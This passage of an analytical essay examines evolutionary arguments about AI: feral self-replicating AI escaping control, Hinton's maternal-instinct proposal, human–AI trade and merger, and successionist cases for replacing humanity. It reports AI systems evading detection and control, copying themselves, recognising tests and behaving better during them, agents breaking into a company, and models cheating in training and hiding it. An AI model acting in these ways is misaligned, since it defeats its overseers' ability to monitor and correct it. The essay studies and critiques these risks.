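According to the HUN-REN Centre's release, any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape control. Antibiotics favour resistant bacteria in the same way. If people delete 20 per cent of the fast variant's copies, well above the break-even rate, the detectable copies multiply by 0.88 in each generation. If one copy becomes undetectable, its descendants multiply by 1.1, a 25 per cent advantage over the detectable ones. If people delete half of the detectable copies, the advantage rises to 100 per cent.

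Strong control also leaves fewer copies in which such a change can arise, so control can succeed without being perfect. Doctors eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, because they prevented enough infections for the virus to die out. But Boudry notes that people have eradicated no other human disease, so the example is only modestly reassuring.

Boudry expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses. Attackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and neither side has won permanently. He thinks people will use domesticated AI to hunt the feral kind, and points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. In a footnote he mentions an exception, the large mammals that humans hunted to extinction, but replies that feral AIs, unlike those hunters, would face opponents that were also intelligent. His argument depends on the defending AIs being about as capable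 as the feral ones and staying on our side.

A reader of his essay adds that escaped AI would be feral rather than wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because their ancestors were pets. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise stay helpful for some time after escaping. Whether its later copies were still helpful would depend on how many generations had passed and whether helpfulness slowed copying.

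### The argument over how close the danger is

Boudry also made his case in a letter to PNAS, published with the biologists' reply in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called their assessment of how near it was "overstated". In an earlier Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he treated natural selection as a proven way of making selfish creatures and instrumental convergence as a much more speculative reason for fear.

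Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, as breeders judge animals, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that developers may have to give up some usefulness to keep a system controllable, and that a system able to deceive people could gain the means to reproduce.

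Boudry answers them in *What Does AI Want?*, saying that dog breeders also judged only behaviour and appearance. He argues that deception requires something to gain, as a harmless moth gains when its markings frighten off a bird. He says a language model has nothing to gain because its future spread does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, and that its apparent deception is an imitation of deceptive people in its training text.

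This fits poorly with Boudry's earlier claim that companies retrain models that deceive and select against deception in later releases. If models caught deceiving are less likely to leave successors, then a model does gain by avoiding detection, in the sense that Boudry applies to moths. He could still say that too few generations have passed for this selection to have had much effect. That is reasonable for present models but less reassuring about later ones.

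Researchers have reported that some current AI systems can copy themselves without human help, in some cases without anyone explicitly telling them to. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not come from evolution, but say it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. For natural selection to occur, the copies must also survive, vary and pass on their differences. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reader of Boudry's essay cites the incident as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed. The break-in shows that people can lose control of where AI agents operate, but not that the agents have started a lineage.

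The April paper had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that natural selection had long been adapting to spread, whereas people have always controlled how AI reproduces. But developers already train AI to program and to find weaknesses in software, so an escaped system could be good at spreading from the start, without first evolving in the wild.

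Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can itself cause harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for avoidable blindness. Yet he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. According to the news release, Müller and colleagues want to go further and put AI reproduction under absolute and centralised human control. This could have considerable drawbacks, because such control would be hard to combine with open-weight models, which anyone can copy after release.

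A regulator would also have to recognise an evolving system. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable limits. They propose that developers assess five properties of a system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
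- whether it can produce new variants, for example by rewriting or retraining itself;
- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, popularity or success at evading removal;
- what it can reach, including websites, rented computers, robots and the procedures of organisations.

Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records showing which memories, tools and modifications each version inherited. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computers or deploy themselves without supervision, and would require shutdown tests before release. They write that regulators should shift from asking how capable a model is to asking, "Can this system become a lineage?"

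Rana and Singh's five properties cover most of what Lewontin's conditions require, and developers could check them without settling whether AI has real goals. But apart from some outright prohibitions, Rana and Singh do not say how much of each property is too much. The worked example suggests also measuring how much faster an unwanted variant copies itself, what share of its copies people can find and remove, and how often they mistake it for an ordinary system. Developers could estimate these rates in sealed tests, but the estimates would be reliable only if the systems behaved the same way after release.

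## Could humans do well beside, or joined to, something more intelligent?

Lineage records and shutdown tests are meant to keep AI systems under human control. Some writers expect control to fail eventually, so they look for cases in which a weaker party did well without it. There are some in nature, where selection can favour care for relatives and exchange between partners, as Boudry and Friederich concede, and where two organisms can merge into one. Writers have proposed versions of all three arrangements for humans and AI. Whether any of them would protect us depends on what protected the weaker party in nature.

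### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that people can keep AI submissive. He told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AIs much smarter than us would have "all sorts of ways to get around that" (Egan, *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*). Like Russell, he expects clever AI agents to develop the subgoals of staying alive and gaining control. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts", so that it still cares about people once it is stronger than them. He called a baby's control over its mother "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*).

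Hinton admitted that he did not know how to do this technically. At a later conference in Toronto, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

An AI that can rewrite its own program might delete its concern for people. Hinton answered this worry at a science festival in Tenerife in October, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). He said a mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer. But an AI would have the same reason to protect bad goals, so somebody has to get its concern for people right before it can resist changes to its goals.

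Hinton says evolution gave mothers their maternal instinct, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*. A baby carries half its mother's genes, and a newborn mammal dies without milk, so females who took no interest in their young left few descendants. Selection could also build on an existing hormone. *The Evolution of the Love Hormone* describes how oxytocin, which is as old as the mammals, first helped with the muscle contractions of birth and the release of milk, and only later came to promote parental care.

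This concern depends on particular brain regions. Rats and sheep lose interest in their young after damage to certain core ones, according to Emotion Researcher's *Brain Circuits for Parental Behavior and Love*. Rats have this concern without being very intelligent, so a machine is unlikely to acquire it just by becoming more intelligent.

A mother rat is attracted to any pup, while a ewe becomes attached to her own lamb. People would presumably want AI to care as broadly as the rat does, but care triggered by a general signal is easier to exploit. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because it begs so insistently. An AI that responded to signs of human need might come to prefer something that gave stronger signs than people do.

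Machines did not evolve under selection for raising young. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) proves that, for one class of learners, concern for others will not arise unless someone supplies it from outside. If neither a system's objective nor the information it receives depends on what happens to a person, the system will learn in exactly the same way whichever outcomes harm that person.

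Balogh then supplies it in a very small simulated world. People become thirsty, and a "child" network can bring them water or do a task that earns it a reward. The water is sometimes poisoned. A "mother" network supervises the child at first and then leaves. Each action has a grade for its effect on the other person: 0 for poisoning, 0.2 for letting a request lapse and 1 for doing no harm. The child may choose only actions graded 0.5 or higher, if any are available.

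A strict limit works better here than a weighting. In a simplified calculation, suppose the child multiplied the reward for each action by its grade. Bringing water, with a grade of 1 and a reward of 3 points of thanks, would score 3. Ignoring the request, with a grade of 0.2, would score 0.2 times the reward for the child's own task, so the child would neglect people whenever that reward exceeded 15. Under the strict limit, no reward could justify neglect. Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

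The limit held because the child could not remove it. Hinton's proposal requires that the child would choose to keep it, and Balogh has no general result showing this. The method also depends on a complete list of harms, which is easy to write when the harms are thirst and poison, but not for human life.

Some critics doubt that the biological model can be carried over to machines. Harrison Dupré, in *Mommy Issues*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all, since parents often have to learn to bond with a child. If they do learn it, that would help Hinton's case, because developers might be able to teach a machine something similar. An April 2026 article on TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts in humans are bound up with chemistry and physiology. That is a good reason not to expect the same feelings in a machine, but a machine might protect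 people reliably through a different mechanism, though this would be hard to check. Hinton worries that AIs will recognise tests and behave better during them, as Volkswagen's cars did when they detected an emissions test.

In many species, even a mother will abandon or kill some of her young when she cannot raise them all, because she leaves more descendants by saving her strength for the others. A baby also has little control over its mother. It can make her get up at night, but she decides what it eats and where it lives. Babies grow out of this position, but in Hinton's proposal human adults would stay in it permanently.

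Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, objected at the same Las Vegas conference that nobody should have to give up their dignity, and called for AI that preserves "human agency". Her objection would apply even if Hinton's method worked perfectly. A reader of *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* suggests that housecats come closest to having aligned a more intelligent species, partly by exploiting the human maternal instinct. Many cats live very comfortably, but devoted owners also neuter them and often keep them indoors, usually for what they believe is the cats' own good.

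### Why trade with someone weaker?

Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, told the conference that people should form collaborative relationships with AI instead of trying to instil human values in it. One advantage of collaboration over maternal care is that a partner who needs something from you has a reason to treat you well even without loving you.

In *We Don't Trade With Ants*, Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't explain a job to them or agree on terms. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning narrow pipes or keeping other insects out of a house, and we could give them sugar in return. Humans and AI systems can already talk to each other, so this obstacle would not apply to them. The usual objection to the idea that a more intelligent AI would trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. It assumes that ants have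 nothing we want and that we could simply take it if they did, which Grace thinks is broadly wrong.

People trade with at least one wild animal that understands a simple signal. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people break the nests open with tools and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues reported in 2016 that honey-hunters in Mozambique raised the chance of a bird guiding them to a nest from 17 to 54 per cent by giving their traditional call. The practice has declined where people can buy sugar and no longer need the bird's help.

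Economists have a more general argument that a weaker party can trade with a stronger one, based on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less of other work to do it. Suppose an AI and a person can each write programs or repair machines:

| | Programs per hour | Repairs per hour | Programs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
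| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs. If it needs ten repairs, it can do them in an hour, but it then writes 100 fewer programs. If it instead gives the person five programs for each repair, it gives up only 50. The person works ten hours and receives 50 programs, when she could have written only ten in that time, so both are better off.

The example assumes that the AI's hours are limited. The result changes if people can build more machines cheaply. Suppose anyone can rent as many AI hours as they like for two dollars each. Ten repairs then cost two dollars, so nobody will pay a person more than 20 cents for one. She can still find work, but she earns at most 20 cents an hour and cannot live on it. Comparative advantage shows that some trade will be better for both sides than no trade. It does not guarantee that the weaker side will earn enough to survive, or that the stronger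 side will prefer to trade rather than take what it wants.

Horses are the standard example of what can happen to animals when their labour is no longer needed. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over most of their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), gives similar figures for England, where 3.25 million horses were at work in 1901 and fewer than 2 million by 1924. He observes that these horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that it was too low to pay for their feed. When Butler compared future people with horses in 1863, he meant it partly as a comfort, because people still depended on horses then.

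The number of American horses later recovered to several million, mostly because people are fond of them and enjoy riding and racing them, and much less because of their labour.

People differ from horses in ways that should help them. Unlike horses, people own land, houses and shares in companies, and could live on the income from machines even if nobody paid for their work. They can also vote for taxes and pensions. And some customers will pay for a teacher or musician because that person is human. These advantages depend on courts, governments and markets continuing to respect people's claims after people have stopped being useful.

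In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) doubt that humans would do well beside more intelligent AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People deliberately influence these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars, so they cannot neglect people too badly. If AI takes over the work, that need disappears, and people's deliberate influence weakens because those who control the economy can also influence elections and opinion. People could lose control through decisions that each seem sensible at the time, without any AI rebelling.

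Suppose taxes on human work supply 80 per cent of a government's income. A general strike would threaten to bankrupt it, so it has to listen to workers. If AI companies later supply 95 per cent, the same strike would threaten only the remaining 5 per cent. The government would no longer have to listen to workers, though it might continue out of habit or principle.

Several governments funded by oil have been able to ignore their citizens, but Norway, a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, has remained one. Institutions can therefore survive after a government stops depending on ordinary taxpayers, particularly if they were strong beforehand. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, and they could refuse an unlawful order. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a future in which AI would do those jobs too.

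Pensioners are also a hopeful case, since working people support them without needing their labour. But many workers love a pensioner, and nearly all expect to become one. An AI would have neither of these reasons to support humans unless people gave it one.

### Becoming one organism

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that merging with machines was probably the best outcome for people. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should form a single team. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones and social media influenced so much of what people did and felt. It might continue through electrodes in the brain, or only through close friendship with a chatbot. Without a merger, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts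 a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Altman's idea of merging humans with machines can be compared with real mergers in biology. More than 1.5 billion years ago, a free-living bacterium came to live inside another microbe, from a group called the archaea. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food in nearly all animal, plant and fungal cells. Host and bacterium became parts of one organism and now reproduce together. Biologists call such an event a major transition in individuality, because it changes the units on which natural selection acts.

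Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that humans and AI could go through such a transition fairly soon. If pairs of partners meet Lewontin's three conditions, he argues, selection acts on each pair as a unit. The partners need not have evolved to cooperate beforehand, because an outside rule can impose these conditions.

He illustrates this with an experiment on bacteria. Researchers put equal numbers of red and green cells into 60 small wells. The cells differed genetically only in the gene for their colour, but the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the researchers kept 30 of the 60 communities and used each to start two new ones. When they chose the 30 at random, green cells had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they chose the communities closest to an even mixture, which looked yellow, the red cells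 survived.

The red cells were the weaker side in this experiment, and they survived because the researchers enforced a rule that eliminated communities in which red cells had dwindled. Rainey expects that under such a rule the partners would eventually evolve ways to maintain the balance themselves, and mathematical models support this. But the red cells had not reached that point, and green would presumably have taken over if the researchers had stopped enforcing the rule.

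Rainey imagines a law that gives everyone a personal AI device and requires parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. A child would then inherit both its parents' genes and an AI shaped by their use, and families whose people and devices worked well together might have more children. He expects people and their AIs to become increasingly dependent on each other. He answers the objection that people have long depended on tools such as hammers by saying that a hammer cannot learn from its user and respond. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what the devices pass on.

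This process would be easy to start, but selection among families is slow. If 1 per cent of human–AI pairs had a trait that led to 10 per cent more children, the trait would take 49 generations, or more than 1,200 years, to reach half the population. AI developers would have redesigned the devices many times by then, so their choices would matter much more than selection among families.

Rainey's *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) suggests a faster route through businesses. Companies compete, but they do not normally have offspring. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were stored in an AI, its owners could copy the AI to a new place and hire new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and the market would favour companies that copied themselves most reliably. Rainey expects such companies to hire and keep people to the extent that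 they comply with the AI's routines. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome, although Rainey reaches it from evolutionary theory.

"Autogenic" refers to transitions that begin with something a lineage has produced itself, as humans have produced AI. Such a product can remain part of the organism that made it, as a duplicated gene does, but it can also harm the lineage it came from. Tasmanian devils suffer from a facial cancer that began in the cells of one animal and now spreads between devils as an independent parasite. Rainey considers three ways AI might develop. It might never reproduce, but influence which humans do well. It might reproduce independently, as in the "ecosystem" scenarios of Müller and colleagues, and then form partnerships with people. Or children might inherit it as part of their upbringing, which he thinks is the clearest route to a new kind of individual.

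Rainey also wrote about this possibility with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes their account, in which humans might supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. Hochberg says this would not necessarily be threatening, because many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy" and still produced more complex and stable forms. This is true of the whole organism, but it doesn't show how the parts fared.

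### Was it good for the mitochondrion?

Mitochondria have done extremely well by number of descendants, with hundreds or thousands in many human cells. But related bacteria are also abundant in the oceans and soils, so the ancestors they share with mitochondria could evidently prosper without joining another cell.

The mitochondrion lost most of its genes. Human mitochondria have 37, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. The instructions for nearly all of the thousand or more proteins a mitochondrion needs are now in the cell's nucleus, which descends mainly from the host cell. A mitochondrion therefore cannot live by itself, and the cell breaks down mitochondria that work badly. This is no misfortune for the mitochondrion, which presumably feels nothing, but people in a comparable position might mind very much.

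Rainey's 2026 paper draws the same comparison. Humans could become like mitochondria, which are essential but subordinate. In every known transition of this kind, the parts lost autonomy, and nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that whoever started the merger will end up in charge.

Even an essential partner may not stay essential. In 2016 biologists reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria, although its ancestors did. It gets its energy in another way, and genes it acquired from bacteria took over the one remaining job it needed mitochondria for. Something similar has happened to humans in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters who were also using computers, and some people concluded that a human and a machine together would always beat a machine alone. Chess programs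 have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

A merger doesn't end every conflict either, as Altman hoped it would. Most plants inherit mitochondria only through seeds, so pollen doesn't spread mitochondrial genes. In some species, mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making working pollen, and the nucleus has evolved genes that restore it. Mitochondria and nucleus have shared a cell for more than 1.5 billion years, and they still conflict where their interests differ. They stay together because both usually depend on the same offspring to pass on their genes, but a person with an implant and the company that controls its software have no such shared dependence.

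### Those who do not join

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, is more hopeful about dependence on technology. In a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, published online as Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, he describes AI as the latest in a series of symbioses. He compares the steam engine to the mitochondrion because both released large amounts of energy that allowed populations to grow. He sees AI as another partnership between people and machines, and therefore as part of evolution rather than something alien.

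He takes three signs of a major transition from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry: the parts can no longer reproduce separately, they divide up the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear. AI clearly fits the second and third, but not yet the first, because people can have children without it. The symbiosis he describes is therefore much looser than Rainey's union, and people have so far kept more of their independence.

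Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that "dependency is vulnerability." His example is a nuclear weapon exploded high above the United States, which could destroy most of the country's electronics without directly harming anyone. In 1924, when only half of American homes had electricity, people would have coped. Today many would die as supplies of food and water failed. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people who can live from the forest without machines, would be unaffected. A society that had handed its decisions to AI might similarly be unable to manage without it, and so could hardly threaten to switch it off.

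He also points out that earlier transitions did not eliminate the organisms that stayed out of them. Bacteria still thrive alongside complex cells, and solitary insects alongside ants and bees. This suggests people might be able to decline a merger with AI and carry on as before. But bacteria can live in many places and on many foods that larger organisms don't use. Human history is less encouraging, because hunter-gatherers once occupied nearly all the inhabited land on Earth and farmers took most of it for crops and animals. People who declined to merge would also need land, and probably electricity, that merged people could use.

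## Why do some people want humanity to have successors?

Successionists want more intelligent beings to take over humanity's leading role, or to replace humans altogether, much as parents may hope that their children will go further than they did. Successionists disagree about what the successors would have to be like and what should happen to the people already here.

### Children who inherit culture

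Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a well-known version of this hope in *Mind Children* (1988). People inherit genes from their parents, but they also inherit culture through speech, books and computers. Moravec expects intelligent robots to take over this cultural inheritance. He predicts that once robots can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they will pass culture directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will no longer be needed.

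Some people want machine successors partly because machines could inherit whole skills and memories, which many people care about more than their genes. A violinist's daughter may get her mother's long fingers, but she has to learn the violin from the beginning. Moravec regrets that so much of what people learn dies with them, while their genes usually survive in children and relatives.

He writes in the book that cultural change will sweep the human race away. But his later essay *The Age of Robots* (1993) describes a gentler future in which people live on taxes from companies run by robots. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". Only humans are ever allowed to vote. Anyone who wants to become far more than human must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth, but receives enough money to set up a home in space, where superintelligence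 has room to grow freely.

This plan fits badly with the image of machines as humanity's offspring. Moravec has few qualms about keeping superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since their builders can make them enjoy it, but few loving parents would plan such a life for a child. He also expects the robot companies to understand human minds well enough to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". If the machines can steer voters that easily, voters may not control them for long, and the comfortable retirement would then depend on the machines' goodwill.

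### Sutton's forecast

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards by trial and error. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how it should be run.
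2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step is meant to rule out a lasting ban. Countries can sometimes restrain a technology without a world government. After 1987, for example, nearly all of them stopped making the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. But substitutes were available, and no country expected the gases to help it dominate the others. Countries would find it much harder to give up superintelligence.

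Suppose countries did agree on a ban, and it had a 2 per cent chance of breaking down each year. The chance that it would break down within a century would be about 87 per cent, but within 20 years it would be only 33 per cent. So Sutton could be right about the long run, and people could still have a great deal of influence over when succession happened and how well they prepared for it.

The fourth step is more plausible when the difference in intelligence is very large. Among humans, the cleverest people rarely run countries, and many of them don't want to. Intelligence brings power to people who seek it or whom others put in charge. Sutton would need to add that superintelligent machines will seek power or that people will give it to them.

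Sutton's conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because he counts AI-augmented humans as successors. His forecast would cover both a world governed by healthy people with brain implants and one in which machines had killed everyone. This breadth makes the forecast more likely to come true but also makes it hard to say how anyone should feel about it. He says that succession could turn out well or badly.

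### Sutton's reasons for pride

Sutton encourages people to be proud of succession. But as Huxley saw, showing that nature will produce something does not show that it is good, and people can be certain that they will die without being proud of it. Sutton therefore needs separate reasons for pride in succession.

His first reason is that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would complete that work. He also asks us to take the point of view of the universe, whose history he divides into four stages: stars, planets, life and designed beings. Living things replicate, so parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Designers who understood intelligence could change it deliberately, and the beings they designed could design others.

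This would be a remarkable achievement, but present AI doesn't quite match the description. Developers train neural networks without understanding most of what happens inside them, so they are more like Russell's bird breeders than designers. Sutton expects other methods to replace today's language models, so he may have later systems in mind. Even if designers understood those systems, they could be proud of their skill only if the systems turned out well.

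Sutton also thinks the world is in a bad state and humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change. Patel replies that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

Sutton adds that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as strangers and feel horror. But if the choice is ours, their being our offspring cannot be the reason for celebrating. We would first need some other reason to think of them that way. Patel points out that even if they were certainly our offspring, that would not be enough, because we would not want to hand power to the next generation of humans if we knew they would be Nazis.

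### Are AIs our descendants?

Robin Hanson thinks future AIs will literally be our descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he argues that evolution made us wary of powerful strangers who live alongside us, but favours helping our descendants, however strange they are. He argues that future AIs cannot be rivals living alongside us because they do not exist yet, so people who fight them as though they were invading aliens are making "a huge evolutionary mistake".

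Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and he thinks most of this has been culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AI our humour, friendship, art, law and love of liberty, and AIs will pass these on when they help to build better AIs.

Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* defines descendants very broadly. If you write a novel that leads someone to write a similar one, the second novel is your descendant. So is a pebble that moves because you kicked another pebble into it, though this line of descent ends almost at once. Hanson says the descendants that most deserve our indulgence inherit many of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants, and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AI to do well by these standards.

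A reader replies that Hanson can extend the word to AI, but that doing so gives nobody a reason to care about AI as they care about their children. That seems right, since a man would not feel obliged to leave his house to a rival who had copied all his habits. An AI trained on the writing of billions of people would also inherit hardly more from any one of us than from a stranger, whereas a child gets half its genes from each parent.

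Hanson's view has another problem by his own standards. Even if an AI is our descendant, it would do enormous harm to our other descendants if it took the Earth from our grandchildren. Hanson compares fear of AI to refusing to let anyone leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those at home. Before anyone has left, he says, all future people are equally our descendants. But he makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less well suited to space. If superintelligent machines were going to compete with humans, nearly all parents could expect their children to be less well suited to the competition, so the exception would cover almost everyone.

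Hanson suspects that people who fear AI are just treating it as an outsider. Carlsmith sets out Hanson's argument in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. People fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder everyone, overthrow governments and take property, or to have goals that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is arbitrary partiality. As Carlsmith recognizes, this conclusion depends on the denial, because fearing AIs more is not prejudice if they really are more dangerous than future humans.

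Hanson's main evidence is that human values have always changed. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, he gives gender, family, work and religion as examples. Many Victorians would be shocked by how their great-great-grandchildren live. But a commenter in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence* replies that people do not typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

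### What children are like

Patel makes better use of the comparison with children. He says sensible parents don't decide that their son will be president, but they do try to raise him to be honest and to refuse to do harm. When Sutton asks whether there are any universal values to teach, Patel answers that parents raise children without settling that question. Sutton agrees that we might try to give AI general principles. If AIs are our children, their makers have a parent's duty to teach them good values before anyone gives them power.

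AIs would be very unlike children in other ways. Most parents want their children, or come to want them, and live with the results of having them. A few companies are building advanced AI, and most of the people it could displace have little say in this.

Children also start out weak and depend on adults for many years, which gives their families time to get to know them and correct them. A machine might become powerful before anyone knew much about its character, and copies of it could be at work all over the world within hours.

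The usual succession of generations is gradual, too. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, less than 1 per cent, and their children rarely cause the deaths. Most people live alongside their children for decades and can expect to have grandchildren. Machines could displace people of every age at once, including children. A couple who lost their home and work to machines, and saw no future for their daughter, would find no comfort in hearing that the machines were their offspring.

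There may still be good reasons to make artificial offspring. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that they could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as children, without replacing anyone.

### Worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, interviews scientists and philosophers about what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held a private symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

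Faggella compared consciousness to a flame, and said it may be the rarest and most important thing in the universe. He described humans as the torch that carries it for now, but thought AI might carry it much further and have joys that we cannot imagine. If so, he suggested, we should let AI do that.

Faggella would not accept just any powerful machine as a successor. He says his interviews are meant to distinguish futures worth striving for from those that are not. The most important condition is consciousness, as in the title of his conversation with the astrophysicist Martin Rees, *Martin Rees If They're Conscious We Should Step Aside*. By that test, a brilliant machine that experienced nothing would not be a worthy successor, even if it spread across the galaxy.

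Others at the symposium asked less of a successor. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that humans don't need to survive, because AIs learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on in them. But a machine might reproduce everything people have written about grief or friendship without feeling either, and Faggella's flame would then have gone out. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, wants people to develop advanced AI as fast as possible, even if that harms humanity. Moving that fast would leave little time to check whether a successor was worthy.

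Faggella's image also leaves out that one torch can light another without going out. So wanting consciousness to spread through the universe is not, by itself, a reason to want humans to disappear. Successionists who do want humans to disappear need a further argument, and they usually argue that humans use up resources that better beings could use.

### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller makes this argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally important way, including the capacity for happiness and love, and that leaving out human vices will be fairly easy. Our bodies and minds evolved to survive rather than to be happy, so we grow old, want things we cannot have, and are often cruel. Artificial beings could be wise, affectionate and permanently healthy.

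Shiller then argues that we have a strong reason to make future generations much better off if we would have to give up comparatively little. Most people already accept a similar claim about harm, since they think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small economic gain. But the choice of climate policy also affects who is born. The people who suffered under the worse policy might never have existed under the better one, so they could not say that it had made them worse off. If the choice is still wrong, Shiller reasons, it must be because it leads to a future with less well-being. The same concern for well-being should then lead us to choose a future with more of it.

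Shiller concludes that if artificial beings would have much better lives than humans and would need fewer resources, the "good and decent" thing for humanity to do would be to replace itself. His conditions are that nobody may use force or be expected to commit suicide, that people may still have children if they want to, and that the last humans should be able to live comfortably, with their artificial offspring for company. Humanity would die out gradually, as each generation had fewer children than the one before.

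If every generation were half the size of the last, humanity would shrink gradually, from 8 billion people to about one in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. But if 1 per cent of people, 80 million, declined to take part, had three children per couple, and raised their children to do the same, their descendants would number more than 8 billion within 12 generations. Humanity could die out without force only if almost everyone agreed to it in every generation. Shiller says that keeping a token number of humans would be consistent with his proposal, but if they were free to have children, their number might not stay small.

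The harm to existing people may also be greater than he allows. Many people hope for grandchildren and want their language, religion or family to continue, and would count losing these as one of the worst things that could happen to them. His step from a duty to avoid harm to a duty to provide benefits is also doubtful. A tenant should not wreck a house before the next family arrives, but she isn't obliged to move out early just because another family would enjoy the house more.

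Shiller admits that his assumptions are open to dispute, and says that anyone who rejects his conclusion should reject at least one of them. The easiest one to doubt is that human vices will be simple to leave out of our successors. Developers have already seen models learn to cheat in training and then hide it, though nobody meant to teach them to do either.

The philosopher Eric Dietrich bases his argument even more heavily on human vice. In his *Philosophy Now* article *After The Humans Are Gone*, he argues that the best thing that could happen to us and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to build intelligent machines and then usher in our own extinction. He blames abuse, discrimination and rape on our evolved psychology and doubts that education can cure them. But if humans are as bad as he believes, they are poorly suited to designing a morally better species.

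### The argument most successionists share

These writers start from different places, but much of their reasoning fits a single argument:

1. It was good that humans replaced their less intelligent forebears.
2. The same reasons would make it good for more intelligent minds to replace humans.
3. Preferring humans is only a bias in favour of one's own species.
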